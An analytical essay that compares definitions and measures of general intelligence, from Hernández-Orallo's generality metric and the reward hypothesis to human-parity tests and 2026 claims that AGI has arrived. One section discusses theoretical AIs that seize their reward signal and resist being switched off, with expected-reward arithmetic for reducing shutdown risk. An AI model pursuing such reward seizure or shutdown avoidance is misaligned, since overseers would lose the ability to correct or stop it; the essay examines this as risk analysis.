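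### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, which depends on the resources the tasks require. They set a limit on difficulty because an agent with limited resources cannot solve everything. They measure the agent's capability separately, by how high that limit is.

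Let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Its *capability* is the area under this curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*. Its *spread* is

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²),

and its *generality* is 1/*S*. The integral in the formula for spread is larger when an agent's successes are on harder problems. For a given capability, it is therefore smallest when the agent has solved all the easier problems first. The following agents have the same capability on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, but very different generality:

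| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

The agent that solves half the problems at every difficulty might be a specialist that solves every problem in half the subjects and none in the rest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how easily one could mistake such an agent for a generalist. In their example, two agents each solve 15 of 24 problems, grouped into six tasks. The first scores at a similar level on all six tasks, while the second scores well on some and fails two completely. The first looks more general, but sorting the problems by difficulty and subject shows that it fails every problem in one subject, even the easy ones, whereas the second reliably solves easy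 problems and fails hard ones.

Real tests gave similar results. In one, 48 people and 12 computer systems completed series of letters. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series of the kind they were written for but failed easy ones that followed a different pattern. In another test, with 496 people and 23 mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

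This metric needs a measure of difficulty, though not a weight for each environment. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts computing time, and any such measure depends on a reference machine. They also compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under another.

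*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that two agents can have the same generality and behave very differently. If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so they can always be ranked by capability. Most real agents are not perfectly general, and the metric cannot rank two of them when one is more capable and the other more general, as with the letter-series programs and most of the people they competed against. It also cannot rank the infinitely general agent if difficulty has no upper limit, because the formulas require the area under the curve to be finite.

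### Bennett's ordering by tasks

In “What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?” (2025), the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. He argues that success also depends on the hardware that interprets the software and on the environment, including the people who judge the result. Changing the hardware or the environment can turn success into failure, so he regards claims about the software alone as pointless. He calls the idea of a purely software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and considers AIXI an example of it.

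Bennett instead compares whole systems, including their bodies, by the tasks they complete. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some that B does not. This comparison also covers how efficiently the systems use data and energy. Bennett imagines two people who learn to fix a table from the same three demonstrations. Both can now fix tables, but the faster learner should also be able to fix something the other cannot, such as a chair.

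This ordering needs no weights, but it often leaves two agents unranked. If completing a task means earning at least 0.5, the generalist completes two of the three tasks and the specialist completes the third, so neither ranks above the other. If the threshold is 0.1, the generalist completes all three and is more adaptable. If the tasks included every computable environment, the buddy environments would prevent any ranking, as long as the threshold lay between their payoffs.

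Counting tasks would make more systems comparable. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) proposes counting the tasks a set of rules can be used to complete, and calls this number the rules' *weakness*. Someone who learns chess by watching a few games could memorise those games or work out the rules. Both fit what the person saw, but the rules are weaker because they also apply to games nobody has played yet. Bennett recommends choosing the weakest rules that fit the examples, instead of the shortest. The 2025 paper reports that, in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rules improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest.

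Weakness is computable if the vocabulary for describing tasks is finite, as Bennett assumes it would be for a physical machine. Bennett also considers weakness objective, because the agent and its environment run on the same interpreter, whatever determines the laws of physics, and nobody can choose a different one to change the result. But Bennett assumes this interpreter is unknowable, so anyone who wants to count tasks must first choose a vocabulary to describe them. If the vocabulary distinguishes a thousand chess problems but only ten ways to cook, a chess program may complete more tasks than a cook.

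## Reward as the measure of success, and the open-ended alternative

Measuring generality requires a choice of tasks and a way to judge how well an agent has done each one. Both universal intelligence and the idea of an infinitely general agent use the sum of a numerical reward, so they cover every goal only if such a sum can express every goal.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes this claim and combines it with a definition by John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, anyone who built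 an agent good enough at maximising reward would have built AI.

In 2021 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind made the stronger claim that reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. On this view, an animal rewarded only for finding food would need perception, memory and planning to find much of it. The definition of the infinitely general agent relies only on Sutton's claim, because the definition concerns which goals an agent can achieve, not where its abilities come from.

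Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals fit Sutton's hypothesis. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between histories. The standard kind of reward depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. It can express a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
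3. *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, this remains true when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome.
4. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

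John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the first four conditions are enough to give every history a number, its utility, so that better gambles have higher average utility. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step brings. But calculating this reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues added, makes that memory unnecessary. If a history begins with step *t* and continues with *h*, its utility is

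*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and γ(*t*) is a discount factor that can differ from step to step.

### Goals that break the conditions

Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner would rather be on time than late, but will not accept any additional risk of a crash to save time. Every gamble between arriving on time and crashing is then worse than arriving late, so continuity fails. A reward function cannot express this priority. If it subtracts 1 for being late and a million for a crash, the taxi maximizes reward by speeding up whenever doing so avoids being late and adds less than a one-in-a-million risk of crashing. A larger crash penalty lowers this threshold, but any finite penalty leaves it above zero.

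Completeness also excludes goals that cannot be compared. Some philosophers think this is true of justice and mercy, which is different from thinking them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject both incomparable and incommensurable goals. One alternative is to use several reward numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several numbers can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies, which one number often cannot. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power comes from breaking at least one of the five conditions.

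Psychologists have shown that people's behavior often breaks the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from how the goal can be stated. Their reply addresses the psychologists' findings but not the case of the taxi's owner, who has stated the goal clearly and means it.

### A task that no standard reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that violate the fifth condition. In one, an agent has two actions and two states and must choose a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it chooses in which state.

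Suppose an agent alternates between a red room and a blue room, each with a left and a right button. In the red room, left earns *a* and right earns *b*. In the blue room, left earns *c* and right earns *d*. The two acceptable policies, which press different buttons in the two rooms, earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* per round trip. The two unacceptable ones, always left and always right, earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the unacceptable policies cannot both earn less than the acceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are. The fifth condition fails because whether left or right is better in the blue room depends on what the agent did in the red one.

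Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues randomly chose sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, standard rewards could not express some of these sets. The share that rewards could express fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another.

The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the agent's history. In the two rooms, rewarding the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time is enough. Legg and Hutter's measure already includes an environment like this. Abel and colleagues leave out such rewards partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. With two possible observations and two actions, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, far too many for an agent to learn the value of each separately.

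That difficulty is practical, so it doesn't affect the infinitely general agent, which is not a practical proposal. The agent's environments can calculate each reward from the whole history, so its goals need to meet only the first four conditions. "Any computable reward" therefore covers every goal that a program can turn into a single running score, a very large class that still excludes the taxi owner's goal.

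### Goertzel's two positions

Goertzel describes the upper limit of generality in terms of reward, but he does not think reward defines intelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called definitions based on maximising expected reward "pathological in various ways", without listing the ways. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of his friend David Weinbaum (Weaver). In this view, an intelligent system revises and improves itself together with its environment. It does not need a single objective, though it may act for a time as if it had one.

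Goertzel has kept his older definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, he still finds it useful for building AI systems but doubts that it will seem relevant to their descendants in a thousand years. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) praises Weinbaum's account and discusses the ability to optimise functions as one of several things to measure. The others include "joy", defined as patterns that persist, and "growth", the creation of new patterns.

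In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel writes that an open-ended system may also be good at maximising computable rewards, but that open-endedness requires something different. AIXI*tl*, the resource-limited version of AIXI, could be poor both at maintaining itself as an individual and at turning itself into something new.

Goertzel's statements are consistent if reward measures one ability of intelligent systems and does not define what they are. But then the infinitely general agent is the upper limit of that ability, not of intelligence as he now understands it.

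### How goals and boundaries form

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that definitions like Legg and Hutter's start too late, with an agent that already has a goal and is separate from its environment. They think general intelligence begins earlier, while the problem is still taking shape. Their main example is evolution, which produced wings without anyone having posed the problem of flight. We can describe wings as a solution only in hindsight.

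Some of Weinbaum and Veitas's objections to the standard definition are weaker than others. They say a "universal goal" would be absurd because actions that serve some goals harm others. That would be a problem for an agent pursuing every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter's measure places the agent in one environment at a time. They also say the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, but Legg and Hutter include such environments if they are computable. However, the definition does take the agent, its boundary and its goal as given, and it cannot describe how any of them arose.

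Weinbaum and Veitas borrow the term *individuation* from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon for the process by which an individual forms. They describe it in a network of interacting parts, such as cells or people:

1. By chance, some parts affect one another more than they affect the rest, which creates a faint boundary.
2. Interactions that work well become more frequent, and the boundary becomes sharper. At a gathering where people speak several languages, for example, they drift towards those they can understand.
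3. The parts come to depend on one another, so that together they keep the group going, as the processes in a living organism do. Events now matter to the group because they help or threaten it.
4. The parts and their relations slowly change. The group survives, but after many changes it may have become something radically different, with different values.

Other theorists who study self-maintaining systems treat survival as the basic value from which the rest follow, but Weinbaum and Veitas think even survival has to develop as a value. They compare values to the price of a product in a large market, which may differ widely between stalls at first and converge as buyers and sellers exchange information.

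### Whether open-ended intelligence can be measured

Weinbaum and Veitas propose a measure of the intelligence at work in a group of parts *P* at time *t*:

Int*ₜ*(*P*) = *F*(*Iₜ*(*P*), *OCₜ*(*P*)).

*I* is the group's *integration*, or how strongly the states of its parts are correlated with one another compared with their surroundings. *OC* is its *operational complexity*, or how many different states the whole group can be in.

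Ten flashing lamps can illustrate why they want both. If the lamps flash independently, they can show 1,024 patterns but are not integrated. If they all flash together, they are highly integrated but can show only two patterns, all on and all off. Five synchronised pairs are partly integrated and can show 32 patterns. Weinbaum and Veitas want such a balance to score highly, but they do not specify the function *F*, so nobody can calculate whether five pairs score higher than, say, two groups of five.

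They also acknowledge that their measure does not show whether the parts influence one another in both directions, or what the signals mean to those parts, and they are not sure that individuation can be quantified in general. A high score would not show that a system could infer anything beyond its training data either, since lamps can be well coordinated without being able to learn. Open-ended intelligence is therefore not yet an alternative to universal intelligence for ranking machines.

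### Reward as a score and reward as a motive

Legg and Hutter score an agent by its reward, whatever the agent is trying to do. Suppose one player in the coin game wants money and another simply enjoys predicting coins. On weighted coins, both count heads, switch to guessing 2 and earn the same amount. If somebody leaves the till open, the first player empties it and the second keeps guessing. Their scores also differ if the game starts to pay for wrong guesses, since the second player doesn't care about being paid.

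An agent cannot score well in *every* environment while ignoring reward, because the reward is often the only sign of the goal. The closer an agent comes to the maximum score, the more it has to behave like a reward maximiser, whatever its internal workings, and AIXI is defined as one.

Goertzel could reply that an infinitely general AI need only be *capable* of achieving any reward. A chess champion who loses on purpose out of boredom is still capable of winning. But universal intelligence counts only the rewards an agent receives, so it does not distinguish an agent that is unable to get them from one that is unwilling. An open-ended agent that lost interest in its task halfway through would score lower, even if it had found something better to do.

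Abel and colleagues note that designers use reward both to define a task and as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. In either case, training selects behaviour that earned reward in the past. The resulting agent might pursue the reward itself, something that usually accompanied it, or no particular goal.

### The fear that a machine would seize its reward

According to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace's write-up of the interview, Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky expects disaster because Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence will maximise reward and will hack its own reward function. Goertzel agrees that disaster follows from this assumption, but he rejects the assumption.

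Theory supports the fear in the case of true reward maximisers. Cohen and colleagues argued that a capable enough AIXI would take control of its reward supply. In a similar example quoted by Goertzel, Bostrom describes an AI that is told to maximise its future reward and fixes the signal at its highest value. Such an AI would also have a reason to stop people from interfering. If it receives a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of being switched off at each step, it can expect a total of about 100. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises the expected total to about 1,000.

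The theory does not show that real systems will be reward maximisers, since training with rewards does not determine an agent's goals. But Yudkowsky's fear does not depend on reward maximisation. Bostrom's other examples involve ordinary goals, such as an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces to do it. In the best-known example, which both Bostrom and Yudkowsky use, a superintelligence turns everything into paperclips because its goal is paperclips, not a reward signal. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *ai ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, they concluded that nobody really knows how to ensure that the actions of advanced AI match human interests. That problem would be just as serious for a machine with no reward signal to seize.

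### Whether open-ended systems would be safer

Goertzel bases his case for safety on the idea that intelligence and goals develop together. He rejects the practical importance of Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, a mind could have almost any goal, however intelligent it is. He compares this to a person's head reassembling itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, which the laws of thermodynamics also allow in principle. He thinks it very unlikely that a superintelligence would organise itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips.

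His upper limit is an agent that can achieve any computable reward in any computable environment. By definition, such an agent could achieve the paperclip maximiser's goal, so the thesis is hard to dismiss in principle. The disagreement is therefore about which minds people are likely to build, which can't be settled by definition.

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to the 2025 book, Goertzel offers two pieces of evidence. The first is that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate. But this is a correlation among animals with a shared evolutionary history, including a long period of caring for their young, which machines do not have. The second is that training can meaningfully influence how large language models behave. This shows that people can shape a machine's behaviour, but it does not show that open-ended systems are safer,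 because Goertzel considers large language models too focused on narrow objectives, such as predicting the next word.

Some of Goertzel's other statements count against the claim. Evolution is the leading example of an open-ended process, and he calls it "extremely cruel and wasteful" by his own ethical standards. He also says a developing mind is necessarily unpredictable and may come to care about fundamentally different things. An open-ended AI that was kind to people at first might therefore not stay that way. He accepts that such a system could learn the wrong lessons from humans, and he offers no guarantee of safety.

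Chace reports that Goertzel expects a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans. Yudkowsky and Bostrom consider indifference enough for catastrophe, because a machine with another use for the Earth would care about us no more than builders care about ants on a construction site. Goertzel answers that advanced machines might go somewhere else and leave us alone, and that we can predict their behavior no better than ants can predict ours. If so, the outcome is too uncertain to justify either Yudkowsky's confidence or Goertzel's optimism.

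### Whether open-ended systems would be more powerful

Goertzel also thinks open-ended systems are more likely to become superintelligent. He imagines one AI that can design any successor it likes and another whose successors must keep its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it should win a competition between them.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because an AI with a fixed goal can still build successors completely different from itself, as long as they pursue the same goal. The fixed goal rules out only designs that would pursue something else, and Goertzel does not show that these are the most powerful ones. He also says he does not think a simple competition between powerful AIs is very likely.

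He has a better argument from child development. Children get better at achieving the goals they started with, but they also become interested in new things, which lead them to new problems and abilities. A machine that always pursued its original goal might never discover some of these. But a fixed goal can also give a machine reasons to explore, as when AIXI tries an unfamiliar lever.

So far, the practical evidence favours fixed training objectives. Large language models learned much of what they can do by predicting the next word, and reinforcement learning has since improved their reasoning. By contrast, in 2015 Weinbaum and Veitas left even a simulation of open-ended intelligence to future work. Ten years later, Goertzel's team was still building Hyperon, which he hopes will develop into an AGI capable of self-understanding and moral agency.

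## Human parity as a rival standard

Goertzel doubts that reward defines intelligence, but he still uses computable rewards and environments to argue against the more common standard, parity with human cognitive abilities. In outline, the argument that Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* is:

1. An agent is general to the extent that it can achieve any computable reward in any computable environment.
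2. Humans can do so in only a small part of these environments.
3. The human level is therefore an arbitrary point on a much longer scale.

Goertzel still sees good reasons to build humanoid machines with intelligence at or near the human level, because people could more easily give them roles in society and work out how they ought to behave.

### Environments nobody will ever meet

The set of all computable environments includes 750-dimensional mazes and random theorems 10,000 characters long, which Goertzel gives as examples of things he cannot handle. Hardly anyone will ever need to handle them, so it is fair to ask why failing at them should count against humans.

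One answer is that nobody knows in advance which environments will turn up. If hunter-gatherers had listed the environments that mattered to them, they would have left out chess, calculus and aircraft. A list of today's useful tasks would mostly cover what AI developers already train their systems to do, so it would be a poor test of inference beyond training data.

But this is a reason to count environments that *might* turn up, not every environment a program can describe, including those too large to run in our universe. Goertzel's pragmatic measure, which he restates in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, allows for this by letting its user choose how much weight each environment gets.

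Even without the strange environments, the human level is not special. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel considers it quite unlikely that humans have the maximum possible general intelligence, even for the goals and environments they are adapted to. Chess is evidence for his view, since humans invented the game and machines play it far better.

The claim that humans succeed in only a small fraction of the environments also depends on how the environments are weighted. If there were ten environments, with complexities of 1 to 10 bits, a person who coped with only the three simplest would succeed in 30% of them by number but 88% by Legg and Hutter's weights, which halve with each additional bit. Humans could therefore fail in almost all environments and still have high universal intelligence.

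Even if humans do badly by any measure, the human level is arbitrary only if nothing important changes there. Water freezes at about 273 kelvins, although the Kelvin scale gives that number no special place. Machines that reach the human level can replace people at work, for example, which is why economists care about that level. Mathematicians would also have a reason to care if humans had crossed some threshold of generality.

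### Whether humans are general

Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in humans and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that humans have general intelligence. In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she said that human intelligence consists of specific abilities that suit the environments people live in. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He accepts the *g* factor from IQ research, but only as a summary of many contributors to the brain's efficiency. He compares it to horsepower, which is meaningful but doesn't explain how a car moves.

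Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, made the same case more bluntly in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people seem general only to themselves. His example was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because they lack the memory to search the possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains, like the large models behind today's AI, are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program) and can therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess than troubled by how they play it.

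LeCun and three co-authors responded a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, limits on memory, time and attention leave humans able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

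The last point is true but applies to every physical machine. A typical rule for labeling each 100-digit binary string as 0 or 1 has no pattern, so writing it down takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰, far more than all the world's computers could store. If humans are not general because they cannot represent such rules, nothing else is general either. The argument therefore counts against the claim that humans have universal intelligence, which Hassabis had not made.

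Chess supports Hassabis's position more than LeCun's. Computers can beat Carlsen, which shows that human skill at the game is limited. But humans also invented chess, which shows that they can go well beyond anything evolution prepared them for. Goertzel's informal definition of AGI is about this ability to go beyond prior preparation.

### What a mind could compute and what it can learn

With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that solves Goertzel's maze. They would write down each position as a list of 750 numbers, keep track of which ones they had visited, and turn back at dead ends. This method eventually solves any finite maze, but a 750-dimensional maze only two cells wide in each direction has about 10²²⁶ cells, so an exhaustive search could be infeasible even for a supercomputer.

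Running a program is much easier than finding one. A cheap computer with enough storage can run any program, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He notes that a universal machine is usually much slower than the machine it imitates, and that the intelligence may lie in the code it is imitating.

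Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is false for any mind whose workings are computable. Legg showed by a diagonal argument that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it never learns to predict, however much time, memory and data it has. A person could follow the program behind that sequence step by step if a teacher supplied it, so humans can do anything computable if somebody tells them how, but they cannot discover all of it from data.

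Some AI alignment researchers go further than Hassabis and hold that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that humans have it. Their argument starts with how people form concepts. A chess player groups moves into a strategy and an economist groups traders into a market, and each can then reason about the group without keeping every part in mind. These researchers think people can build new concepts out of old ones without limit, so memory and speed restrict how much people can think about at once but not what they can eventually understand. As evidence, they point out that humans can work out how other animals solve problems. If every species had only special-purpose abilities, one would expect animals such as octopuses to keep succeeding by methods that no human could understand.

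This shows that humans have a wider range than other known species, but not that their range has no limits. People cannot list the things they are unable to conceive of. A sharp threshold for running any program does not imply one for learning, since some extremely simple systems can run any program and learn nothing. Animals also seem to differ from one another by degrees, as do successive language models.

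Even if there is a threshold, human performance may be the wrong place to set it. *General intelligence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, warns against assuming that anything able to solve a very wide range of problems must perform at a roughly human level. A machine might cross the threshold while still doing most things worse than people, or outperform people at most things without crossing it.

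### Definitions based on human parity

Researchers can test for human parity, whatever its theoretical standing. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues adopted what they called a pragmatic goal for measuring progress.

In 2023 Meredith Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them, measured in percentiles of human performance. A percentile means little unless readers know the comparison group, because a program that plays chess better than half of all adults may lose to nearly every member of a chess club.

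Legg helped define universal intelligence, but he has also used a lower standard that compares machines with people. He calls it "minimal AGI", and it applies to agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 he said minimal AGI could arrive as early as 2028.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed parity definition in *A Definition of AGI*, where they define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which abilities vary together across a century of intelligence tests. They adapt human tests to measure ten broad abilities in AI, score each out of ten, and require all 100 points for AGI.

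| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but could not retain anything new from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness by having the model reread large amounts of text each time, which is expensive and fails for work that builds up over weeks. A high total can also hide it, and they give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would have a form of amnesia.

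They also compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts. But in a sum, a high score for one ability can make up for the absence of another. If the overall score were the lowest of the ten, both models would get zero.

The parts of the test that most directly measure learning are worth only 15 points out of 100. Storing memories is worth ten, and induction, or working out the rule behind some examples, is worth four. Adaptation is worth one, and requires a system to infer an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 got two points for induction and none for adaptation.

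*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with using a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. But they still have to choose how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also leave out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that they exclude six physical or sensory abilities from one standard psychological list of 16 broad abilities. That paper appeared in November 2026 and still took its frontier model scores from the 2025 table, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

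A parity definition can also be based on learning. Bennett counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, so the test is the range of things it can learn to do rather than what it can already do.

Goldfeder and colleagues would give up the term AGI. They object that parity definitions call human abilities general when they are not, and that no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

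One of their arguments for specialisation is that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but an agent that estimates a coin's bias by counting heads can use the same method for coins of any weighting. Their proposal also keeps humans as a minimum standard, since a system must be able to surpass humans at everything humans do. They leave "useful" undefined, so somebody still has to choose which tasks count beyond the human ones.

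### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they first ruled out requirements that individual humans don't meet either, such as perfect knowledge or mastery of every subject. In their view, general intelligence also doesn't require a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

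They then judge machines as people judge one another, by behaviour. They describe three levels of evidence:

1. *Turing-test level*, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one such test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. *Expert level*, which includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
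3. *Superhuman level*, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and noted that few humans reach the third. They concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models. They set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence because they consider it too disconnected from most discussion of AI. LeCun could therefore accept their comparison and still deny that either humans or models are general.

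Critics reply that the definition shifts during the argument. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement that it have a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, a system that cannot do it falls short of their own standard. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

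Other objections question whether behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, points out that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call such a table intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Under Goertzel's definition it would not be AGI, because it infers nothing. Whether language models resemble such a table depends on how their answers relate to their training data, and test scores alone are not enough to determine that.

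In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that there is no need to invoke intelligence to explain what language models do, because their known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough. This argument is less convincing, because engineers know how they trained the models but not how the resulting networks solve particular problems. Bergen himself says that researchers do not understand why the models succeeded. Besides, a complete account of how neurons work would not show that humans lack intelligence.

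Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on standard tests reveal little about how a system copes with new situations. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models remained confident. The three also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening a term that originally meant flexible competence across many environments. That is a fair description of what Goertzel and his collaborators meant, but Gubrud's earlier definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work.

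Other verdicts in 2026 differed just as widely. At Davos in January, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* concluded that AI did not meet the most prominent definitions, because it was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September that AGI had arrived, and that the critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Mitchell had predicted in January 2025 that people would redefine AGI to fit whatever systems they had.

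### A skilled slow learner and an ignorant fast one

Two imaginary systems show how much depends on the definition. The "veteran" has trained on an enormous number of examples and matches skilled adults at every established cognitive task, but needs 10,000 attempts to learn a new one. The "beginner" knows almost nothing but can learn any task a human can, usually within ten attempts. If both play 100 rounds of a newly invented card game, the beginner will play well in about 90 of them, while the veteran will barely improve.

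On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the veteran might get every point except the 15 for induction, adaptation and storing memories. The beginner might get full marks for the six abilities that depend least on knowledge (reasoning, working memory, storing memories, vision, hearing and speed) and nothing for the other four.

| Definition | Veteran | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: inference well beyond training data | Not AGI | AGI, if it also learns quickly in very unfamiliar domains |
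| Morris and colleagues: range of tasks and human percentiles | High level | Low level |
| Legg: "minimal AGI" | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities | 85%, so not AGI | 60%, so not AGI |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks | AGI | Not AGI |
| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | Not AGI | AGI, if its range is as wide as a scientist's |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: learns to exceed humans | No | Yes, if it goes on to surpass them and learns useful tasks they cannot do |

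Universal intelligence is missing from the table because nobody can calculate either system's score. The beginner would probably score higher, since most simple computable environments look nothing like established human tasks and an agent has to learn what they reward. But existing knowledge also counts toward the score, so a veteran whose knowledge happened to fit the simplest environments could do better.

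Chen and colleagues defend slow learners by pointing out that a master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is just as good at chess as one who needed a single year. But if both now take up Go and learn at the same rates as before, one will be a master in a year and the other in ten. The example supports counting a skill however long it took to acquire, but it doesn't support treating the two players as equally able to acquire the next one.

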